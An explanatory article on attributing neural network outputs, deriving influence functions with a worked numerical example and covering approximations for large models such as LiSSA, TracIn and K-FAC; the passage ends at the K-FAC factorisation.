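# Influence Functions and Model-Agnostic Explanations of Neural Network Outputs

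## What is opaque in a neural network, and which question to ask

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It has a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. An automatic procedure called training sets them by fitting the function to a collection of examples. The resulting network often works well, but nobody can say why it gave one output and not another. Two approaches address this problem. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, use the network's parameters to estimate which training examples affected an output. Model-agnostic explanations need only inputs and outputs, because they infer what mattered in an input from how the output responds when someone changes it.

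### Parameters, loss and training

In *Deep Learning*, an introduction for mathematicians, Higham and Higham (2018) built a network small enough to write out in full. It sorts points on a map into two categories, which the reader can picture as successful and failed oil wells. The two coordinates of a point enter at the input layer. Each artificial neuron in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds a number called a bias, and passes the total through the sigmoid, a fixed curve that squeezes any value into the range between 0 and 1. The results go to the next layer, which does the same with other weights and biases. After layers of two, three and two neurons, the network outputs two numbers, and the larger one determines the category. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, 23 in total.

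Current networks are much bigger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*, or roughly a hundred billion times as many. Current networks also have a more elaborate architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections. But the core ideas of the small networks in textbooks are also present in the most advanced models, as Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) note in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*.

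Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For each of their ten training points, Higham and Higham set a target, (1, 0) for one category and (0, 1) for the other, and took half the squared distance between the target and the network's two outputs. The loss is the average of these values over the ten points. Since the data do not change, the loss depends only on the 23 parameters, and training is a search for parameter values that make it small.

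The gradient guides the search. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter goes up slightly. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

$$p \to p - \eta \, \nabla \text{Loss}(p)$$

where $p$ stands for all the parameters together and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Because the loss is an average over training examples, so is the gradient, with one contribution from each example. Computing every contribution at every step would cost too much on a large dataset. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and a step that suits its own batch may well raise the loss on the rest.

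Higham and Higham then added a single training point, at coordinates (0.3, 0.7), and reran the whole optimisation to see how the boundary between the two categories changed. This takes little computation with eleven points, but a large network would need a full training run for every example tested. Influence functions estimate the outcome without those extra runs. Even in the toy problem, the solver found no acceptable solution for some starting values and some positions of the points.

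Once training stops, the parameters stay as they are. Running the finished network on a new input is called inference, and nothing in the network changes while it happens. An output thus depends on the input and, by way of the parameters, on the training set. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, put both dependencies into one expression:

$$Y = \text{Model}(X; \theta(X^{\text{tr}}))$$

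$Y$ is the output, $X$ the input, $\theta$ the parameters and $X^{\text{tr}}$ the training data.

### Inference-opacity and training-opacity

People who call neural networks opaque often leave it unclear which of two kinds of opacity they mean. Anders Søgaard distinguishes them in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque when they cannot say, on inspection, how its parameters came from its training data. He attributes inference-opacity to the network's size and training-opacity to the many small updates whose order affects the result.

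He gives the example of a doctor who has to justify a cancer diagnosis. She can point to a patch in the corner of the x-ray that looks like a tumour, or she can say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. Both justifications may be true, but the first doesn't explain how she came to find such patches suspicious, and the second doesn't specify which symptoms matched.

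Mucsányi and colleagues list three barriers to transparency: an organisation may conceal how its system works, the public may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, and the model's workings may not fit human-scale reasoning. Søgaard's definitions of opacity concern the third, so a model can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Anyone with the parameters could print every multiplication behind an output, but the printout would be unlabelled and far too long to follow. Donner and colleagues point out that nobody specifies in advance what a neuron should detect, and that networks find patterns in data that people only afterwards recognise as features.

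### Four meanings of "why this output?"

Suppose a network labels a scan "tumour". A radiologist checking the label will probably ask which parts of the scan mattered. An auditor who suspects that some training scans are mislabelled wants to know which training examples mattered. An engineer repairing the network may ask what computation took place inside it, meaning which neurons or layers carried the information from the scan to the label. A fourth question arises more naturally with loans, where an applicant rejected by a bank's network wants to know what change would have altered the output.

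The expression from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* helps distinguish these questions. Asking about training examples means imagining a different $X^{\text{tr}}$ with the same input. Asking about parts of the input, or about a change that would have reversed the decision, means varying $X$ while keeping $\theta$ fixed. To ask about the computation, one can keep both $X$ and $\theta$ fixed and inspect or overwrite the intermediate numbers that pass between layers.

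| Question | Methods | Access needed | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which training examples mattered? | Leave-one-out retraining; influence functions and related gradient methods | Training data, plus either the parameters or the means to train again | A score for each training example |
| Which parts of the input mattered? | Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values; input gradients | Queries only; parameters for input gradients | A number for each pixel, word or data field |
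| What change would have altered the output? | Search for counterfactual explanations | Queries only | A changed input that yields a different output |
| What computation took place inside? | Activation patching and other kinds of component attribution | Parameters and internal activations | A score for each neuron, layer or connection, or a map of a subnetwork |

Leave-one-out retraining, the reverse of the Higham experiment, removes one training example, trains the network again and measures the difference. Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square and records how much the output changes. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes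 accordingly.

The technique a method uses is a poor guide to the question it addresses. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared attribution to input features, to training data and to internal components, and found that all three use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. A "gradient-based" method may use the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, to attribute the output to the input, or the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, to attribute it to training examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues also note that feature attribution may give no sign that a model relies on sensitive features, while an analysis of its components uncovers neurons that encode biased patterns, so an auditor who looked only at the input could miss the bias.

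The parts of an input that contribute to an output are easy to confuse with the edits that would change it, since researchers usually find both by altering inputs. But the two can differ. An applicant's age may contribute more than anything else to a loan refusal, while the smallest change that reverses the refusal is asking for a slightly smaller loan. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish wanting evidence for a prediction from wanting to know how the model would behave under different values, and treat these as needs that call for different explanations.

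Whichever method is used, a "why" question can still be ambiguous. People who ask why P happened usually mean why P happened rather than some alternative Q, and they often leave Q unspoken. In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues give the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", which could mean why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael. If the scan network has the labels "tumour", "infection" and "healthy", the features that favour "tumour" over "healthy" need not be the ones that favour it over "infection". Partly for this reason, Mucsányi and colleagues deny that "why?" has a single correct answer. In practice, the person who wants an explanation has to pick a number to explain, such as the score for "tumour" or the gap between two scores, and different choices can give different explanations of the same output.

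The choice of question should depend mostly on what the asker intends to do. If a language model prints what looks like a person's home address, whoever has to remove it needs to know where in the training data it came from. A list of the prompt words that raised the address's probability is of limited use for this. A rejected loan applicant, on the other hand, can do nothing with a ranking of strangers' loan files from the training data.

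### Inside and outside methods

The access column in the table divides methods by the kind of evidence they use. An inside method uses the network's parameters, gradients or internal activations. An outside method, or model-agnostic method, uses only inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues argued for outside methods because of their flexibility, since the same procedure works on a neural network, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) or whatever replaces them, and the explanation can be in words even when the model operates on long lists of numbers that stand for words. However, *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 survey for practitioners, warns that the explanations can vary with the sample of inputs and outputs used to produce them. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) adds that such an explanation is not guaranteed to reflect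 how the model reached its decision.

Influence functions are an inside method because they require access to the model's parameters and training data, which someone who can only query the model doesn't have. *Traceprop*, a paper from September 2026, explains that the usual gradient-based attribution methods start from a saved copy of the finished parameters and compute a gradient for every training example. The stronger methods need another pass over the training set, and the preparation often takes more computation than the fine-tuning run (the additional training of an existing model) that it is meant to explain.

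But the scores from gradient-based methods estimate the effect that adding or removing training data would have had, as *Concept Influence* (2026) explains in relating these methods to retraining. A high score for one old scan means roughly that the network would have favoured "tumour" less if it had been trained without that scan. The score does not show which neurons responded to the patch or what the later layers did with their signal. "Inside" therefore refers only to where the evidence comes from, not to what the explanation is about.

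Leave-one-out retraining fits the division badly. It resembles an outside method because it requires no gradients and compares only outputs, but it also requires the training set and control over training, which a user with only query access doesn't have.

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well an outsider can answer the question about training examples by computing the scores on a stand-in network trained on the same data. The stand-in's scores approximated the target's well when the two networks belonged to the same architecture family, even if they differed in size. When the architectures were mismatched, the scores failed to align, even after the researchers used the target's answers to queries to make the stand-in imitate it. They also found that untrained networks can give informative scores, so some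 of the signal must come from the data and the architecture rather than the trained parameters.

All of those experiments require the outsider to have the training data, because they assign scores to training examples. NDTV notes that users can download and run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. That is enough for activation patching or input gradients, but downloading the parameters does not by itself provide the training set.

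The word "model-agnostic" can be confusing because some people apply it to any method that works across architectures. Input gradients work on practically every neural network, but they require a backward pass, a calculation that runs from the output back through the parameters to the input, so they count as an inside method. They also fail on models such as random forests, whose output changes in jumps and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. LIME works on random forests.

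Someone who can only query a network can still approximate an input gradient, if the service returns scores and not just a label. Mucsányi and colleagues describe raising one colour value of one pixel from 232 to 233 and running the network again, which lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5 to 96.4 per cent. Repeating this for every other value in the image approximates the whole gradient. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original picture. Someone with the parameters can compute the gradient with one forward and one backward pass.

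## Computing the influence of one training example

An influence function uses a derivative to avoid the extra training run that leave-one-out retraining requires. The derivative is the rate at which the parameters, or an output, would change if one example counted slightly more in the training loss. This rate can be used to estimate the effect of removing the example.

Statisticians used the idea for other purposes long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied estimators, which are rules such as the mean or the median that turn data into a number. He treated an estimator as a function of the data's distribution and used its first derivative to study how robust it is to small changes in that distribution. The mean is not robust by this standard, because a single stray value can move it arbitrarily far if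 the value is extreme enough.

Regression analysts had the more practical worry that a few data points might determine most of a fitted line. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed a measure of each point's contribution to the fitted coefficients. *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) is the usual reference for the formula that machine learning researchers later adopted. Cook (1986) thought that Hampel's influence curve, though valuable for designing robust estimators, might hinder this kind of diagnosis more than help it, because the curve relies on the true distribution behind the data.

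This early work used tiny datasets and models, sometimes with 24 data points and 10 parameters. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied the formula to neural networks and showed how to compute it without constructing the enormous matrix it contains.

### Deriving the formula

Write $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the training examples, each an input with its label, and $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$. The training loss is the average

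$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

and $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters that make it smallest. The derivation requires that $R$ have second derivatives and be strictly convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and Mucsányi and colleagues are frank about the usual response, which is to assume it during the derivation, ignore it in practice and hope that the method still works.

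Removing an example is all or nothing, so it has no derivative. The trick is to turn removal into a dial. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and let $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ be the parameters that minimise the new total:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \big[ R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) \big]$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ changes nothing. Each example already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ and $\epsilon = +1/n$ counts it twice.

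At the bottom of a bowl the gradient is zero. The new parameters therefore satisfy

$$0 = \nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon)$$

Nobody knows $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ without training again, but for small $\epsilon$ it lies close to $\hat\theta$. Call the difference $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. Near $\hat\theta$, each gradient is approximately its value at $\hat\theta$ plus its rate of change times $\Delta$. The rate of change of a gradient is a matrix of second derivatives. For the training loss this matrix is the Hessian, $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$, which describes how steeply the loss curves in every direction. Substituting both approximations gives

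$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \big[ H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta) \big] \Delta$$

Two terms drop out. The gradient $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because training ended at the minimum. The product of $\epsilon \nabla^2 L$ and $\Delta$ is negligible because $\Delta$ is itself proportional to $\epsilon$, so the product shrinks with $\epsilon^2$. Solving what remains for $\Delta$ and dividing by $\epsilon$ yields the influence of $z$ on the parameters:

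$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{params}}(z) = \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The influence of a training example $z$ on the parameters is a vector with one entry for each parameter. In the 23-parameter network of Higham and Higham, it would have 23 entries, each giving the rate at which one weight or bias changes as $z$ is upweighted in the training loss. Multiplying the vector by $-1/n$ estimates how the parameters would change if $z$ were removed from the training set.

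A list of parameter shifts explains very little to anyone, so the last step converts it into an effect on a particular output. By the chain rule, the rate at which the loss on a test input changes is the gradient of that loss multiplied by the rate at which the parameters change:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{loss}}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

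The result is a single number, the influence score of $z$ for this test input. The chain rule also works for any other quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters. For example, replacing the test loss with the gap between the scores for "tumour" and "infection" changes only the first factor.

### The sign and the three factors

In Koh and Liang's formula, a positive score means that giving the training example more weight would raise the loss on the test input, so the example is harmful for that input. A negative score marks a helpful example. Many people find this sign convention backwards. Mucsányi and colleagues drop the minus sign so that helpful examples get positive scores, and Koh and Liang also use the negated score when they list the most helpful images. Readers of a ranked list of training examples need to know which convention it uses, or they may mistake examples that supported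 an output for ones that worked against it.

The formula has three factors: the training example's gradient, the test input's gradient and the inverse Hessian. They are easiest to see in logistic regression, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the input values and passes it through the sigmoid. Suppose there are two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and let $\sigma$ be the sigmoid. The score then becomes

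$$-\,y_{\text{test}}\, y \cdot \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^{\top}x_{\text{test}}) \cdot \sigma(-y\theta^{\top}x) \cdot x_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

The term $\sigma(-y\theta^{\top}x)$ comes from the training example's gradient and equals the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label for that example. An example that the model fits almost perfectly therefore has almost no influence, while an outlier can have a large influence. The matching term for the test input scales all of that input's scores equally, so it does not change the ranking of training examples, but it makes the scores small when the model's output is confidently correct.

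Mucsányi and colleagues rewrite the formula in terms of the Hessian's eigenvectors, the directions along which the Hessian acts as simple multiplication, which makes the role of the inverse Hessian easier to see. In each direction, one multiplies the training gradient's entry by the test gradient's entry and divides by the curvature. The score is the sum of the results, with the formula's sign in front. Suppose both gradients have an entry of 1 in two directions, a steep one with curvature 10 and a flat one with curvature 0.1. The steep direction contributes 0.1 to the sum and the flat direction contributes 10. The flat direction contributes more because the other training examples barely constrain the parameters there, so a single example can move them a long way. Moving the parameters along the steep direction would quickly raise the loss on those other examples, which holds the parameters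 in place.

Koh and Liang checked that the training-loss term and the inverse Hessian both matter. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of digits, and then recomputed the scores with each term removed. Without the training-loss term, many examples with almost no influence received large scores. Without the inverse Hessian, all training images of sevens were scored as helpful for a test image of a seven and all images of ones as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. The full formula identified many sevens as harmful to the prediction on the test image. One of them differed so much from the test image under the model that training on it made the model less likely to classify the test image as a seven.

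This result counts against the popular shortcut of explaining an output by showing the most similar training examples. That method would have missed the harmful sevens, which are probably what someone investigating an error most wants to find.

### A worked example with four numbers

The calculation is short when the model has one parameter, $\theta$. In this example, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each value $z$ is half the squared error, $L(z, \theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The mean of the data minimizes the average loss, so $\hat\theta = 4$. The gradient for a data point is $\theta - z$, and the second derivative is 1 for every point, so $H = 1$.

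For the point 10, the gradient is $4 - 10 = -6$. Its influence on the parameter is $-1 \times (-6) = 6$, so giving it more weight raises the mean. Removing the point means setting $\epsilon = -1/4$, which gives a predicted shift of $-1.5$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual shift is $-2$.

Now take a test value of 1. Its loss at $\hat\theta = 4$ is 4.5 and its gradient is 3, so the influence score of the 10 is $3 \times 6 = 18$. The score is positive, which means harmful, and the predicted change in loss on removal is $-18/4 = -4.5$. The true loss at the new mean of 2 is 0.5, a change of $-4.0$. The same steps for the other points, and for a test value of 3, give these results:

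| Point removed | Shift of the mean: predicted | True | Loss change for test value 1: predicted | True | Loss change for test value 3: predicted | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +2.25 | +3.50 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.50 | +2.22 | +0.50 | +0.89 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.75 | +1.06 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −4.50 | −4.00 | −1.50 | 0.00 |

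Each predicted shift of the mean is 3/4 of the actual shift. Removing a point removes its contribution to the curvature of the loss as well as to the gradient. With one of four points gone, the curvature is 3/4 instead of 1, so the parameter moves further than the original Hessian implies. The derivation omits this effect because it drops the term in $\epsilon^2$. Dividing the predicted shift of $-1.5$ by 3/4 gives the actual shift of $-2$.

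With 55,000 data points the same correction would be about 0.002 per cent, because every point supplies an equal share of the curvature when estimating a mean. In a larger model, one unusual example may supply most of the curvature in some direction. The formula can then badly underestimate the effect of removing that example, even with a large dataset.

The predicted losses have a second error, because the chain rule treats the test loss as a straight line with the slope it has at $\hat\theta$, but the loss is a parabola that flattens towards its minimum. For the test value 1, combining the correct shift of $-2$ with the straight line would give a predicted change of $-6$, and combining the shift of $-1.5$ with the true parabola would give about $-3.4$. The prediction of $-4.5$ is fairly close to the actual change of $-4.0$ partly because the error in the shift makes the predicted decrease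 too small, while the straight line makes it too large.

For the test value 3 they don't cancel. The loss starts at 0.5, so the predicted fall of 1.5 would make it negative, which is impossible for half a squared number. In fact, the mean moves from 4 to 2, which is just as far from 3, so the loss stays the same. Ranking the four points by the size of their predicted effect on this test value would put the 10 first, though it is the only one whose removal leaves the loss unchanged.

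### Computing scores for a small network

A network's Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. For $n$ examples and $d$ parameters, building the matrix takes on the order of $nd^2$ operations and inverting it takes another $d^3$, which is infeasible for most networks.

But the formula uses the inverse Hessian only in a product with a gradient. Multiplying the Hessian itself by a vector $v$ is fast, because the product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Comparing the gradients at two nearby points gives an approximation. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with the fixed vector $v$, and differentiating the result. For a single training example, this Hessian-vector product takes about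 as long to compute as an ordinary gradient and doesn't require storing the Hessian.

Since the Hessian is symmetric, one can also group the factors so that the expensive part involves only the test input. The procedure is then:

1. Compute the gradient of the test loss, $v = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$.
2. Find the vector $s$ that satisfies $Hs = v$, using only Hessian-vector products.
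3. For each training example, compute its gradient, multiply it by $s$ and change the sign. The result is its influence score.
4. Multiply the score by $-1/n$ to predict how the test loss would change without that example.

Step 2 runs once per test input, however many training examples there are. Each training example's score then requires one gradient and one dot product with the same $s$.

Koh and Liang describe two ways to carry out step 2. The first, the method of conjugate gradients, solves $Ht = v$ by minimizing $\tfrac{1}{2}t^{\top}Ht - v^{\top}t$. Each step requires one product $Ht$. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer. The drawback is that every step goes through the whole training set, because $H$ is an average over all examples.

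The alternative is stochastic estimation, which Koh and Liang adapted from an algorithm known as LiSSA. It relies on a series familiar from school: for a number $h$ between 0 and 1, $1/h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \dots$ With $h = 0.5$ the terms 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on add up to 2. The same series works for a matrix whose curvatures all lie in that range, and one can build it up step by step. Start with $s_0 = v$ and repeat

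$$s_j = v + s_{j-1} - \nabla^2 L(z_j, \hat\theta)\, s_{j-1}$$

where $z_j$ is a training example drawn at random for that step. A single example's Hessian is a noisy stand-in for the average, so one runs the whole sequence several times and averages the results. If the curvature is too large the series diverges, and one has to scale the loss down first. Very small curvature makes it slow instead. At a curvature of 0.001, about 37 per cent of the answer is still missing after a thousand steps. That is awkward, since flat directions can contribute the most to the score.

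Neural networks add a further difficulty because their loss is not bowl-shaped. The curvature may be zero in some directions, where dividing by it is undefined, and negative in others, so that the supposed lowest point does not exist. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal and so raises the curvature in every direction by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a curvature of $-0.005$ becomes 0.005 and a curvature of zero becomes 0.01. Damping also makes the series converge faster, but it changes the answer because it reduces the weight of the flat directions that would otherwise have counted most.

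Training also tends to stop before the loss reaches a minimum, which leaves a gradient $g$ that is not zero. Koh and Liang worked out what the formula measures in that case. If one reweights $z$ and then takes a single step towards the minimum of the local quadratic approximation, the parameters move by roughly

$$-H^{-1}g \;-\; \epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The first part is the change that continuing the unfinished training would have produced anyway, and it is the same whichever example one reweights. The second part is the same influence formula as before. One can therefore still use the scores to distinguish training examples, provided the network is close enough to a minimum for the quadratic approximation to hold.

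These methods are practical for small networks. For language models with billions of parameters, even the repeated Hessian-vector products take too much computation, so researchers use structured approximations of the Hessian, such as K-FAC.

### Koh and Liang's comparison with retraining

These approximations can be tested by removing a training example, retraining the model and comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted one. Koh and Liang did this in 2017, first with a model that meets the assumptions, a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 MNIST images of all ten digits. They picked a test image that it misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative, and retrained without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

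Stochastic estimation was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps each. These runs made 50,000 random draws in total, fewer than the number of training images, so they did not sample every image. A single run gave noisier scores but still identified the most influential images.

Koh and Liang also tested a linear support vector machine, whose loss has a kink. The second derivative doesn't exist at the kink and is zero on either side of it, so the Hessian contains no information about how near an example is to the kink. The formula greatly overestimated the effects. When they computed the scores with a slightly rounded version of the loss, without changing the trained model, the correlation with the results of retraining rose to 0.95. Many networks have similar kinks in their neurons, and Koh and Liang suggest that the same substitution could work there.

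"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tested a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and breaks the assumption of convexity. The network was tiny even for 2017, with 2,616 parameters, and was trained on a tenth of the MNIST training set, because the test required retraining it many times. It had still not converged after 500,000 training steps, and its Hessian had to be damped with $\lambda = 0.01$. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

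That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Mucsányi and colleagues saw two groups of points in the plot behind it that follow the overall trend, with little correlation inside either group. Two well-separated groups are enough to produce a high correlation, so the scores may have distinguished examples that raise the loss from examples that lower it without ordering them reliably within each group. Koh and Liang also started each retraining run from the already trained parameters and continued for 30,000 steps. This keeps the network near the point where the approximation is most accurate, whereas training from scratch could have ended far from it.

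The experiment shows that the formula can give some information about a network that violates its assumptions, but in later experiments on deeper networks, its estimates often matched the results of retraining much less closely.

### The dog-and-fish comparison

Koh and Liang also used the scores for their original purpose, which was to find out how a model arrived at an answer. They trained two classifiers to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, with 900 training images of each. One was a support vector machine that compares images pixel by pixel. The other was Inception v3, then a leading image network, with every layer frozen except the last, which turns the network's internal features into a label. They chose a test photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly and computed the influence of every training image on each model's result.

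In the support vector machine, a training image had less influence the more its pixels differed from those of the test image, and very different images had almost no effect. Among the similar ones, images of fish were mostly helpful and images of dogs mostly harmful. The model worked much like a lookup of the nearest images, and the two most helpful images resembled the test image only superficially.

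Distance in pixels mattered much less for the Inception network. Its two most helpful training images shared the distinctive markings of a clownfish, but both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful images were dogs. Training only the last layer of a network amounts to logistic regression on its internal features, so the logistic regression formula shows how a dog can help. A dog has the opposite label to the test fish, which reverses the sign of its score. If its features, once adjusted by the inverse Hessian, also point the opposite way from those of the fish, the sign reverses again and the dog helps. Roughly speaking, training on such images labeled as dogs made the network more confident that the test photograph was not a dog.

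Both models gave the same correct answer, so an accuracy table would not have distinguished them, but an influence ranking did. This is a good demonstration, though a favourable one, because the two models were so different in kind that most researchers would have predicted some difference. The scores show only that those images helped, so the claim about clownfish markings also depends on people looking at two pictures and noticing what they have in common.

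The frozen layers also limit what the influence scores cover. The Inception network could respond to clownfish markings because it had already been trained on a much larger set of photographs. Koh and Liang started from that trained network and scored only the 1,800 images used to train the last layer. The scores show which of those images led the network to connect certain features with the label "fish", but the photographs from which it learned the features received no scores.

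## Approximating influence in large networks

Koh and Liang's convolutional network had 2,616 parameters, so its Hessian had about 6.8 million entries. A network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take two million terabytes. Inverting the matrix would take on the order of $10^{27}$ operations, or more than 30,000 years on a chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second.

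Stochastic estimation avoids building the matrix, but it often takes thousands of steps for each output, and each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) reports that influence functions had previously been applied to networks of at most 300 million parameters.

Computing the gradients of the training examples also takes a lot of work. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) estimates that doing so for the whole dataset takes about as much computation as one training pass over it, which often costs more than a million dollars when the dataset is a language model's pretraining text. Saving the gradients doesn't help much, because they take up too much space. One gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so the gradients for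 two million short texts would take up 32,000 terabytes.

### Comparing gradients without curvature

The approach that requires the least computation leaves out the Hessian. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, which tracks the loss on a test input during training. A training example's influence is the sum of the falls in test loss over the updates that use it, minus the sum of the rises. If every update uses a single example, the influences of all examples add up to the net fall in test loss over training.

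Measuring this directly would require knowing the test input before training starts. But an update on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, so for a small learning rate the test loss falls by roughly $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. Pruthi and colleagues compared this estimate with the actual change at individual steps in a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978. The practical version of TracIn computes the dot product only at $k$ checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

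$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate used between the previous checkpoint and checkpoint $i$. The formula treats each example as used once between consecutive checkpoints. Positive scores indicate helpful examples, the opposite of Koh and Liang's convention.

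Without the inverse Hessian, steep and flat directions get equal weight. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the two directions contributed 0.1 and 10 to the score, but in a plain dot product each contributes 1. TracIn also measures only the immediate effect of an update, not how it changed later updates. Methods that differentiate through the whole training run include those later effects but need much more computation.

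TracIn has an advantage over leave-one-out retraining when the training set contains copies. Deleting one of two identical scans may change nothing because the other remains, so leave-one-out retraining can score both as unimportant. TracIn scores each copy by the updates it caused during training.

TracIn's scores depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints. Late in training, the loss is flat and the gradients are small, and Pruthi and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. However, developers often release only the last checkpoint. With a single checkpoint, TracIn reduces to a dot product of two gradients, which many later papers use as a baseline.

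### Approximating the curvature layer by layer

To keep some curvature, one has to replace the Hessian with something smaller that has an inverse. The usual first step is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The loss curves for two reasons: it is a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are themselves curved functions of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first kind of curvature, as though the network were linear near its trained parameters:

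$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^{\top} H_i^{\text{out}} J_i$$

$J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to each parameter, and $H_i^{\text{out}}$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs.

For a model with one parameter $w$, output $w^2$, target 1 and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w^2 - 1)^2$, the true second derivative is $6w^2 - 2$ and the Gauss-Newton value is $4w^2$. At $w = 0.5$ these are $-0.5$ and 1. At $w = 1$, where the model fits its target perfectly, both are 4. For the usual losses, the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ has no negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

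The substitution also changes what the score estimates. Grosse and colleagues describe the estimated quantity as the effect of giving an example more weight while penalising any movement of the parameters and outputs from their current values, a penalty that is absent when retraining from scratch.

$G$ is still as large as the Hessian. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, or K-FAC, shrinks it in two steps. First, it ignores curvature between parameters in different layers, which leaves one block per layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 16.8 million weights, that block still has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries.

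The other step uses the structure of a layer's gradient. At one position in a text, let $a$ be the list of numbers that enter the layer and $g$ the gradient with respect to the numbers that leave it. The gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is simply $g_i a_j$. The block consists of averages of products of two such gradients, and K-FAC replaces each average of a product with a product of averages:

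$$G_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top} \otimes gg^{\top}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[gg^{\top}\big] = A \otimes S$$

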